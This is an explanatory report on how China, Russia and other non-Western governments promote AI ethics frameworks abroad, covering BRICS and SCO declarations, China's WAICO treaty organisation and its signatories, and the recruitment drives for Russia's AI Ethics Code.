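# How non-Western governments promote AI ethics frameworks abroad to build coalitions

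## What is an AI ethics framework, and why would a government want others to adopt its own?

An AI ethics framework is a published set of principles or conduct rules for artificial intelligence. Some are titled codes, charters or declarations, and most are voluntary. Companies, universities and engineering societies wrote many of the early ones, but governments write them too, and several outside the West have sought foreign signatories for theirs. China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, India and Brazil all do this in some form. They work through the United Nations, bodies of their own, and two existing groups, BRICS (named for the initials of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic body with members from Belarus to China. Most of the states they try to recruit belong to the Global South, a loose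 name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

### Frameworks, laws, standards and treaties

Smart Dubai, then the emirate's office for digital services, published a set of AI principles in 2019. Companies in Dubai are not legally required to follow them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, is a binding law, and regulators can fine a company up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover for the worst breaches. A technical standard is narrower and defines a quality in terms an engineer can check. IEEE, the international engineers' association, published a standard in 2021 on the transparency of autonomous systems. It grades a system by how much its users, accident investigators and others can find out about why it acted as it did. Standards are optional unless a law or a contract requires them.

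A treaty binds states. Six governments signed the *Charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* in 2002, but it took effect only after they had begun to ratify it, and it requires registration with the United Nations. Treaties on AI are still rare. The Council of Europe opened one for signature in 2024, and China has since used a treaty for one of its own projects, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai body based on a July 2026 agreement.

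Nearly everything else that these governments promote abroad is soft law, meaning international texts that states endorse but that create no legal duty. The declaration from the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 is a typical example. The United States, China and more than 80 other countries endorsed it. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), it contained voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments.

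### Why principles from different countries look alike

AI ethics frameworks tend to endorse similar values. In an early study, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI principles and guidelines, most of them from after 2016, and sorted their contents by hand into eleven values. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six values each appeared in fewer than half, including freedom and autonomy (34), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

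This agreement comes partly from how broad the headings are. Under "justice and fairness" the researchers counted words as different as equality, diversity, accessibility, consistency and the right to challenge a decision. Under the avoidance of harm they counted both "safety" and "security". A government worried about hackers and a charity worried about biased hiring software could therefore be counted as supporting the same two principles. Voluntary principles are also easy to adopt, and a government is unlikely to argue publicly for opaque and unfair machines.

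Jobin and colleagues found that documents naming the same principles differed in how they interpreted them, why they valued them, which issues and people they applied them to, and how they proposed to carry them out. On transparency, some documents called for developers to disclose source code, others the data they used, and others only the system's limits or the fact that a machine was involved. Data protection offices and non-profit groups mostly wanted audits, while companies mostly offered technical fixes. Principles could also conflict with each other. For example, developers who want to remove bias from a system tend to need larger and more varied data sets, which is at odds with giving people more control over data about themselves.

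For non-Western and Western frameworks to converge in a way that would change what people do, they must agree on the same duties or practices. Two governments can both write "human control" or "security" into a text and still disagree about who controls what and whose security is at stake.

In the 2019 comparison, American bodies issued 20 of the 84 documents and British ones 14, together more than a third. India and the United Arab Emirates had one each. No African or South American country appeared independently, and the list has nothing from China or Russia. Some of that gap probably comes from the search, which covered only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. But Jobin and colleagues also worried that richer countries were shaping the debate at the expense of local knowledge and cultural pluralism.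 Chinese, Indian and Brazilian diplomats have since made much the same complaint.

### What a government gains from foreign signatures

One reason for a government to promote a non-binding AI ethics framework abroad is to win support in UN votes. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so Kyrgyzstan counts for as much as Japan, and developing countries hold the majority. A foreign ministry that has already endorsed a form of words will find it awkward to vote against the same words later, so collecting early signatures on a voluntary text is an easy way to prepare for a vote. The SCO Charter lists the search for common positions on issues in international organisations as an area of cooperation. In BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), leaders asked for more weight for developing countries in global decision-making and wanted AI governance "with the United Nations at its core".

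Governments can also have commercial reasons for promoting their frameworks. Many of the states that sign lack the computing power, data, trained staff and models to build AI systems themselves, and promoters often offer help in getting them, known as capacity-building. A country whose engineers have trained on one supplier's models, under rules that supplier already meets, has some reason to keep buying from it. Recipients hope to benefit too. *How Saudi Arabia benefited from engaging with BRICS at India summit* (Jambi, 2026) lists technology transfer and digital technology partnerships among the kingdom's possible gains. It is hard to say how much the ethics text itself adds, since the same governments would be selling anyway.

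Prestige is an easier motive to see. BRICS Business Magazine's *The Indian Initiative* (2026) measured the summits' success by their number of signatories, listing more than 90 countries and organisations for New Delhi, compared with 29, 11 and 60 for the three earlier summits in the series. It also presented India as claiming the role of "architect" of global AI standards, having previously been a consumer of them.

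Promoting an ethics framework abroad can also bring a government influence more slowly, through technical standards. Ethical principles can become the basis for standards, and standards can carry legal force in trade. The IEEE standard on transparency, for example, grew out of ethical principles the association had published earlier. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments that write technical regulations should normally start from the relevant international standard if one exists. So if a state's vocabulary enters a standard early, other countries' import rules may suit its firms years later. The process is long and any step can fail, but the early steps require few resources.

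The motive officials state most openly is protection from rules that others write. The EU's AI Act applies to a company in Bangalore or Shenzhen if it sells its system in Europe, and neither India nor China had a vote on it. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, closed the first day of the 2026 BRICS summit by asking for the Global South to have an equal part in making future technologies and the rules for them, according to The Hitavada's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration with consensus* (2026). Eleven days earlier, SCO leaders had asked for global rules under which all countries take part, decide and benefit equally. The Chinese text of their declaration, in Xinhua's *上海合作组织二十五周年比什凯克宣言* (2026), also includes a passage against misusing AI to damage any state's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity.

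Such passages draw on the idea of digital sovereignty, the claim that each state may set its own rules for data, networks and AI on its territory. A small country that depends on foreign cloud companies can reasonably want this. Critics say the same claim helps governments justify state control, meaning the use of AI, or of rules about AI, to monitor people or decide what information they see. Jobin and colleagues also reported the suspicion that companies publish ethics principles to avoid regulation, and a government that dislikes binding international rules could promote a voluntary code for the same reason.

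### BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

Governments that want many signatures at once go to groups that already meet every year. Four countries, China, India, Iran and Russia, belong to both groups below.

| Group | Members, with year of joining | Unsettled or associated |
|---|---|---|
| BRICS (10) | Brazil, Russia, India, China (2009); South Africa (2010); Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, United Arab Emirates (2024); Indonesia (2025) | Saudi Arabia, invited in 2023; ten partner countries as of July 2025, among them Belarus, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Nigeria |
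| SCO (10) | China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan (2001); India, Pakistan (2017); Iran (2023); Belarus (2024) | Dialogue partners, among them Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates |

Sources disagree on whether Saudi Arabia is a member of BRICS. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the kingdom neither accepted nor declined its invitation, but President Vladimir Putin of Russia announced it as a member when the deadline passed on 1 January 2024. In May 2025, TimesLIVE (2025) reported that Riyadh was still holding off, with a visit from President Donald Trump due and American technology deals under negotiation, even though the BRICS website listed it as a member. The Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) counts eleven members, including Saudi Arabia, while *India’s BRICS presidency faces serious challenges* (2026), in the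 Saudi newspaper Arab News, counts ten and leaves it out. The Saudi foreign minister represented the crown prince at the September 2026 summit, and Jambi's headline on the visit used the careful phrase "engaging with BRICS". The number of countries behind any BRICS text on AI therefore depends on whether Saudi Arabia is counted.

The SCO and BRICS both work by consensus. Under the SCO Charter, a decision passes without a vote if no member objects. A member with doubts can put them on record without stopping the decision, and it can stay out of a joint project while the others go ahead. Each state then carries out the decision under its own national law. IANS's *SCO leaders sign Bishkek Declaration at 26th Summit in Kyrgyzstan* (2026) reported that the leaders signed a protocol in Bishkek in September 2026 to amend the Charter, but under the Charter's terms amendments must be ratified before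 they take effect. BRICS has no founding treaty, and any one member can block a joint declaration.

The yearly declarations of both groups are soft law, and consensus shapes their content. BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May 2026 but issued no joint text because they disagreed about the Middle East, as Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026) described. By September, after long consultations led by India, negotiators had agreed on a declaration. Four sources told Singh, Acharya and Sharma (2026), in *BRICS agrees to joint declaration in test of unity despite Mideast tensions*, that it would condemn unilateral aggression by any country and probably name none. Wording on AI is also agreed by consensus, so its inclusion shows that no member objected strongly enough to block it, which is weaker evidence of support than every member wanting it.

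### The Western safety agenda

The texts that these governments respond to, borrow from or reject come mostly from rich democracies. In May 2019 the OECD, a group of mainly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles on human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. These principles are also soft law. Brazil endorsed them from the start, and a month later the G20, which includes China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia, welcomed principles drawn from them.

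Since 2023, attention has moved to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and to the risks it poses. Frontier risk means large-scale harm from these models, including misuse for weapons or cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Western safety agenda is the set of policies on AI risk that the United States, Britain, the EU and their partners have pursued since then. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which focused mainly on the dangers of AI. The second, in Seoul in May 2024, had a similar focus. Meanwhile, Britain, the United States, Japan and others set up AI safety institutes, government offices that test powerful models. The EU went further by passing the AI Act, which bans a few uses, such as social scoring, sets requirements for high-risk systems, and requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious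 risks.

The American position changed in January 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration. Britain also declined, because it found the declaration too vague on global governance and inadequate on national security. In September an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The American and British governments both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes that year.

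Western governments disagree about AI governance. In Paris, one ally thought the rules were going too far and another thought the text avoided the hard questions, while France, the host, signed the text along with most of the EU. Japan and South Korea belong to the same policy family but are not geographically Western.

Non-Western governments are not a single camp. China signed the statement at the 2025 Paris AI summit, which India co-chaired. Iran and the United Arab Emirates both belong to BRICS but spent much of 2026 on opposite sides of a Gulf conflict. India and Pakistan are rivals, yet both belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Brazil, India and Indonesia hold competitive elections, while China is a one-party state, so their officials may not mean the same thing when they write that AI must respect national law.

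## How did China turn its AI principles into an international organisation?

China went from a statement of AI principles to a treaty organisation in under three years. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2026 his foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the agreement to found WAICO in Shanghai. The principles barely changed, but China's offers to developing countries became more specific. Its requests did too. At first it asked countries to agree to a text, and later it asked them to join an organisation and pay dues.

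### The 2023 Initiative

Xi chose to make the announcement at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of governments that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Most of those governments did not take part in the Bletchley Park summit two weeks later, where 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration on AI safety.

Much of the Initiative would have been uncontroversial in Britain or the EU. China called for systems that people can review, monitor and trace, for testing according to the level of risk, for privacy and fairness, and for AI that stays under human control. Other passages were more obviously political. China wanted suppliers to obey the laws of any country where they provide AI, and it opposed using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another state's affairs. It said that every country, whatever its size or social system, has an equal right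 to develop AI. It also objected to exclusive groups and to coercive measures that disrupt AI supply chains. This was clearly aimed at the United States, which had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China the day before Xi spoke.

At this stage China asked very little of other governments. The Initiative had no members or signing procedure, and a government could support it with one line in a joint communiqué. In return, China offered developing countries open-source technology and assistance, but only in general terms and without specifying amounts.

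Near the end of the 2023 text, China supported discussions within the United Nations framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI. Beijing was then talking about an institution that would come out of the UN, which bears on the later argument about WAICO.

China still uses the Initiative, and in November 2025 submitted it to a UN commission on science and technology as its contribution to a discussion of AI and development (China, 2025). The preamble gives development and security equal weight. This suits governments with little AI industry of their own, because they can endorse safety without promising to slow anything down.

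### Training courses and a declaration

In 2024 China added some practical help to its principles. That July the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, and the World AI Conference, which Shanghai has hosted every year since 2018, issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024). The declaration called for global cooperation and for AI to be developed with safety, reliability, controllability and fairness, but it added little to the Initiative.

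In September 2024, Wang Yi presented a more useful document, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, at a meeting in New York that China ran jointly with Zambia. The plan covered digital infrastructure, AI in industry, staff training, data and safety. Most concretely, it promised ten training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. Ten was few for more than a hundred countries, but ministries could at least apply for them. China and Zambia then set up a "group of friends" at the UN, an informal club of states that back a cause, which governments could join for free. Caixin Global (2026) later linked the progress of WAICO to this joint work at UN headquarters. Zambia became one of WAICO's founding signatories.

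### The Action Plan and the proposal of July 2025

On 26 July 2025 the World AI Conference issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation at the conference's opening. Three days earlier the United States had published its own AI action plan, with sections on exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

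The Chinese plan sets out tasks for governments, companies, research institutes and standards bodies in thirteen points, but has no budget or timetable. China asked governments to build clean power and data centres, use AI in public services, set efficiency standards for AI's energy and water use, assess risks and manage AI systems in tiers. It wanted technical standards to go through existing international bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, and it backed two UN projects then under negotiation, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. It also offered developing countries support with infrastructure, laboratories, safety-testing platforms, training and shared data sets.

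The full text, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as a possible "international public good", a phrase Chinese officials use for things that one country supplies and others may freely use. The phrase fits open-source models well, because anyone can download and run them, but it fits computing power badly. Chips and electricity cost money, and Chinese companies were short of the best chips themselves.

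Li's proposal went further than the plan. China provisionally chose Shanghai for the headquarters and presented the body as a supplement to the UN that would respect national sovereignty, Pandaily reported in *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). To attract members, it offered training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, expected members to draft technical and ethical guidelines together and promised that membership would be open.

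The institution proposed in the 2023 text had therefore moved out of the UN. Chinese officials have not explicitly explained the change, but the likely reason is that a UN agency with real powers would have needed the agreement, or at least the money, of governments that did not want one, above all the American government. A separate treaty needs only the states willing to sign it. In August 2025 the General Assembly settled the terms of the scientific panel and the dialogue, neither of which can make binding rules.

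### A year of recruiting

No country formally announced membership for almost a year before the signing, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which drew on Reuters. Xi promoted the proposed organisation at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

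On 17 June 2026 the government released a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, which set out China's proposals for international institutions, with AI as one topic. Wang Yi used the press conference to invite all parties to join WAICO, according to *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026). Zhou Haibing, the deputy head of China's economic planning agency, called the UN the main channel for AI governance. He pointed to China's existing training for developing countries and its AI work through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. He also rejected technological monopolies and closed models of development, terms Chinese officials usually use for American AI companies and export controls. By then, China was asking foreign governments to send someone to Shanghai in July with the authority to sign.

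### Who signed

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), listed deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among them, along with a deputy head of the Russian president's office. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Ministers signed for Brunei and Togo, and diplomats stationed in Beijing signed for the other six, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, published the full list of signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

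| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (with Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
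| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |
| All | 29 | 8 | 37 |

The count has since risen by one, to 38. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported the new total on 10 November without naming the newcomer. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, using the same number that week. Chinese officials now describe all 38 as founding members, including those that missed the ceremony.

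SESEC reported a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their actual share of the world's population is closer to two-fifths, and more than 40 per cent of those people live in China.

No member of the G7 or the European Union has signed, and neither has India. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that delegates from 102 countries and international organisations came to the Shanghai conference, so most of the governments that attended did not sign. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the opening and praised the project, but Thailand was not among the 37 signatories. Seven of the eleven countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have signed.

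Countries can sign up to WAICO without choosing a side. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia have signed and also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a forum linked to the OECD that does not include China. SESEC treats the partnership as WAICO's counterpart among richer countries.

### What the agreement contains

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, went through the agreement article by article. Article 2 has four aims. Members are to develop AI with a human-centred approach and make it available to all, to widen cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access to AI, and to deal with its risks together while promoting AI that is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy". Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and turns the aims into functions:

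- matching members that need AI products or services with members that supply them
- capacity-building
- coordinating members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- joint science and an open-source ecosystem
- promoting global governance that converges with the UN process
- cooperating with other international organisations

None of these functions obliges a member to test a model, publish an audit or amend its own law. The treaty is binding, but it only commits states to an organisation. Their ethical commitments remain about as weak as they were in 2023, though members could later agree on firmer ones.

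WAICO is run by a Council and a Secretariat. All members sit on the Council, which makes the decisions and meets in plenary session once a year under an elected chair. The Secretariat carries out those decisions. According to SESEC, the Council may create subsidiary bodies and working groups, and may admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. SESEC's description of the observer rules does not mention companies, universities or campaign groups.

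Unlike BRICS and the SCO, WAICO can adopt decisions over a member's objection. The Council first seeks consensus. If every effort to reach it fails, the Council can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. If all 38 signatories ratify, the quorum would be 26, and a vote of 18 to 8 could then carry a decision. China has no veto under this rule. Its influence would come from hosting the Secretariat, from any funding it provides, and from what most other members want from it.

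Members pay annual contributions on a scale based partly on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into classes, including a separate one for the least developed. The Council may consider a country's level of development and capacity to pay. WAICO may also accept money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from cooperative projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese or American AI company could therefore pay for a WAICO programme if the Council agreed.

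Any state may join with the Council's approval, and Magliveras found no political or technical criteria for entry. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and still has to pay anything it owes.

The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, very few for a body with 38 signatories. The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to the decision published by Xinhua. China was the first to ratify, and preparations for full operations were still under way on 10 November, so the treaty was then two ratifications short. Xi announced the organisation's creation in July, but it is not yet legally complete. Magliveras worries about what happens if the minimum is reached and few others follow. With three members, two would make a quorum and could decide everything between themselves.

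### What China offered with it

Xi made three promises when he opened the conference the day after the signing, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). China will provide 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years. It will develop AI application centres with six regional groups: ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the SCO and BRICS. It will also help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese early-warning system for dangerous weather.

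These offers are larger than the ten courses of 2024 but still modest. A thousand places a year, divided among WAICO's other 37 signatories, would come to about 27 each. The offers come from China, not WAICO, and Xi made them to developing countries and regional groups in general, without requiring membership. A government that did not sign can probably still apply, which weakens the case that China won signatures by offering training places.

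Some leaders wanted more than training. Caixin Global reported that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China. SESEC listed the organisation's own priorities as capacity-building, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN's existing goals on development and digital cooperation. Matching supply with demand could turn out to be the most important. Most members have little AI to sell and China has a great deal, so it is likely to send a lot of business to Chinese companies.

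### Does WAICO support the United Nations or compete with it?

China's argument starts with who gets to take part in AI governance. Xi has said AI development should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and not a solo by one country. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, took part in none of seven leading AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts how the G7 invited the heads of frontier AI companies to the leaders' table at Évian, France, in the summer of 2026. Most developing countries had no seat there. WAICO is open to any state, and according to Magliveras, Lesotho's vote counts as much as China's.

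Chinese officials also argue that they are filling a gap the UN has left. The agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter and lists convergence with the UN process as one of WAICO's functions. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. The next day, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he told the conference. His remarks are useful to Chinese diplomats trying to persuade hesitant governments.

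Guterres did not commit the UN to anything, however, and he has no power to do so on behalf of its members. Xinhua, a state agency, also chose which of his words to report. According to Caixin Global's fuller account, he praised Chinese open-source models but also asked for mutually recognised standards, based on international law, for model testing, risk identification and liability. He said the UN would soon propose its own fund for AI development. He seems to welcome help but expect the UN to remain at the centre.

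A Chinese research institute, summarised in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, contrasts WAICO with a US approach of export controls and small exclusive groups. The comparison is partisan, but even a critic can see WAICO's appeal. Veronika Blablová is a researcher at CEIAS, a Bratislava think tank that studies Asia. In its set of expert comments, *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), she observed that American rules on foreign access to advanced models had changed quickly and confusingly, which could make China look like the steadier partner.

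The main objection to WAICO is that it sits outside the UN, is based in the country that designed it, and may spread that country's rules. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, made this case in the CEIAS collection. He sees WAICO as one of several parallel institutions that Beijing is building on the norm of cyber sovereignty, its version of digital sovereignty, without the constraints of human rights law. He argues that China prefers forums where only states negotiate to those that include civil society and companies, and that it backs the UN selectively on that basis. The observer rules, as SESEC describes them, are consistent with this argument. He thinks WAICO can matter without replacing any UN body, because it can convene governments, train officials and coordinate standards until Chinese practice looks normal, and its members can then argue for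 that practice in the UN.

This could have the most effect on technical standards. "Align and coordinate" can mean making two countries' systems work together, which everyone needs, or persuading one country to adopt the other's specifications. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, the intergovernmental body for communications among post-Soviet states, puts harmonised technical standards first among WAICO's functions and regards the result as a step towards balanced rules. SESEC, which looks after European interests in Chinese standardisation, saw a resemblance to the Belt and Road programme. It left open whether the structure would produce real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice. WAICO has no working Council and therefore no standards to examine, so the evidence does not yet support either reading.

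Magliveras starts from the UN's weakness on AI. Its resolutions are not binding, nobody there is negotiating a treaty to regulate AI, and he thinks others will now try to take over the work it has left undone. If WAICO did produce binding rules, he thinks the UN's dialogue and scientific panel could hardly ignore them. WAICO would then both compete with the UN and supply it with material. But WAICO is a voluntary matching service, far from producing binding rules that Brazil, Iran and Serbia would all accept. Beijing also risks little by supporting the UN while Washington opposes any strong UN role, because proposals for one are unlikely to get far.

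Blablová doubts that rule-making is the right thing to focus on. On present evidence, she sees WAICO mostly as a container for projects that China already ran with individual countries, useful for widening China's circle of partners and building a standing group of supporters at the UN. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through Chinese infrastructure and models than through documents. A ministry that builds its services on a downloaded Chinese model takes on that model's built-in limits and tendencies, whether or not its government has signed anything.

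This route depends on Chinese companies continuing to give their models away. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, pointed out in the same collection that free models leave their makers little power to charge, and that fierce competition within China is already reducing profits. If the companies cannot earn enough to keep competing, China will have less to offer WAICO's members, however good the agreement is.

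## How does Russia recruit foreign signatories to its AI ethics code?

Russian recruiters mostly approach organisations, whereas Chinese diplomats ask governments to sign. Any company, university, association or ministry, in Russia or abroad, can join Russia's National Code of Ethics in the Field of AI by sending in a form, without government approval. In April 2026 the code's website, the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, showed 1,294 signatories, most of them Russian. The last published list of foreign signatories, from June 2025, has about 80 names, only one of which is a ministry.

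### What the code asks of those who sign

The AI Alliance, an association of Russian companies, wrote the code. Its members at the time included Sberbank (the country's largest bank, now branded Sber), the search company Yandex, the social media company VK, the telecoms operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the state-run Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF). The government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development were co-authors, according to the state news agency TASS. HSE University in Moscow contributed experts, and the AI Alliance says more than 1,000 people discussed the draft. The first signatories joined on 26 October 2021. The code is a form of industry self-regulation, but the state helped to write it and controls several of the companies behind it.

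The original text, the AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021), covers only civilian AI, and only matters that Russian law does not already regulate. Much of it resembles the OECD principles. Signatories should assess risks to people's rights, protect personal data, tell users that they are dealing with a machine when their rights or critical parts of their lives are at stake, and let a person cancel a system's decisions. A human or a company is always responsible for what the system does. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko quoted this last rule at an international youth festival in September 2026, according to RT's *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

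Other clauses are weaker than their headings suggest. The rule on discrimination covers only intentional discrimination and exempts companies that openly declare they treat groups of users differently, even though the listed factors include political views and religion. The code encourages outside risk assessment only for critical systems in special cases, and only where it would not expose trade secrets. The word "must" appears mostly where the law already applies. The chapter titled "Interests of developing AI technologies above the interests of competition" contains mild provisions, mainly on fair comparisons between systems and more sharing of data and tools.

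The article on self-improving AI is more unusual. Under it, developers should work together to identify ways of creating "strong" AI, meaning systems with general abilities, and to prevent the threats it may pose. The article also states that the use of strong AI "should be under the control of the state". Russian companies agreed to this two years before the Bletchley Park summit. The article does not define strong AI or set any tests or thresholds.

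In August 2022, Ludmila Bogatyreva, head of digital solutions at the Russian agency Polylog, complained that the code called for human supervision where "reasonably applicable" without giving criteria, according to TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*.

### Ethics officers, a commission and no penalties

To join, an organisation applies to the Commission for the Implementation of the Code, which considers the application and adds the organisation to a public register. On joining or within two months, the new signatory should appoint an AI ethics officer, who is responsible for applying the code internally and is the contact for ethical questions. This gives the Commission a named person to contact, which many voluntary frameworks do not provide.

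The AI Alliance provides the Commission's secretariat. The chairman, Andrey Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, and other members come from Yandex, the telecom operators MTS and Beeline, universities, the legal profession and the government's Analytical Center. Seven working groups cover subjects such as medicine, education, justice and journalism. The Commission and the groups have issued recommendations on self-driving cars, the transparency of algorithms and digital replicas of people.

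Anyone can send the Commission a question or report an unethical use of AI, and it promises a reply. In one published answer, it said that telling people they are talking to a machine is desirable, but that a universal requirement to do so would often be unjustified.

The code has no sanctions, such as fines or a procedure for expelling signatories, although one working group is supposed to assess whether they comply. The closest it comes to an incentive is a provision that membership "may be taken into account" when organisations receive support. That could matter to a Russian start-up hoping for a state grant, but it probably means little to a software firm in Ghana or Bangladesh.

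### A version with Russia taken out

The 2021 text was hard to sign from abroad because it required compliance with "the legislation of the Russian Federation", cited Russia's National Security Strategy among its legal foundations, and applied to AI used in Russia or affecting people there. By May 2023 the AI Alliance had an English version for foreigners, *AI Ethics Code* (2023), which removed most of these provisions. Signatories now follow "national legislation", which can be any country's. The new version also drops the references to Russia's "national priorities" and proposes an international school of AI development instead of a "national school".

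The editors also left a blank where the 2021 text named the AI Alliance as the body running the Commission. Presumably an association in another country could fill in its own name and run the code locally, but there is no sign that any has.

The code defers to local law, which makes it easy to adopt almost anywhere but weakens its meaning somewhat. A signatory in Portugal has to follow EU data protection law, and one in Myanmar has to follow whatever the authorities there decree, although both have made the same promise on paper. The clause on strong AI remains, with "general" replacing "strong", so a foreign company that signs accepts state control over the use of such systems, though the text does not specify which state.

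### Signing ceremonies and the changing totals

Most foreign signatories join at conferences, where Russian organisers bring in foreign delegates, hold a signing ceremony and then announce the new total of signatories. The best-known venue is AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference in Moscow. Eleven organisations signed there in November 2023 in front of Chernyshenko. Four were foreign, from Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Cuba, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Journey* (2023). President Putin usually speaks at the conference. Before his 2024 speech, he toured a display of Sberbank's AI products with the bank's head, German Gref, according to the Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024). Delegates who attend to sign the code can therefore also see AI products that are for sale.

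The Alliance has also recruited at other events. Fifteen foreign companies signed at the Russia–Africa forum in 2023, and ten Belarusian organisations joined at two technology forums in Belarus. Eight of the sixteen organisations that signed at the AI Ethics Forum in October 2024 were foreign, including some from Malaysia, India, Argentina and Serbia (AI Alliance, *New participants join AI Code of Ethics at AI Ethics Forum*, 2024). The biggest foreign signing was at the Global Digital Forum in Nizhny Novgorod on 6 June 2025, when 33 organisations from 22 countries joined (AI Alliance, *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition*, 2025).

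Contacts with governments have been fewer. The Alliance presented the code to Uzbekistan's new advisory council on AI in October 2022, and a Russian delegation later signed a memorandum on AI ethics in Tehran, but neither step made the other government a signatory to the code.

| Date | All signatories | Foreign signatories |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | over 330 | 27 (doubtful) |
| Mid-2024 | over 400 | not given |
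| September 2024 | 820 | not given |
| October 2024 | over 800 | 27, from 20 countries |
| Just before 6 June 2025 | over 900 | more than 50 |
| After 6 June 2025 | over 900 | more than 80 |
| April 2026 | 1,294 | not given |

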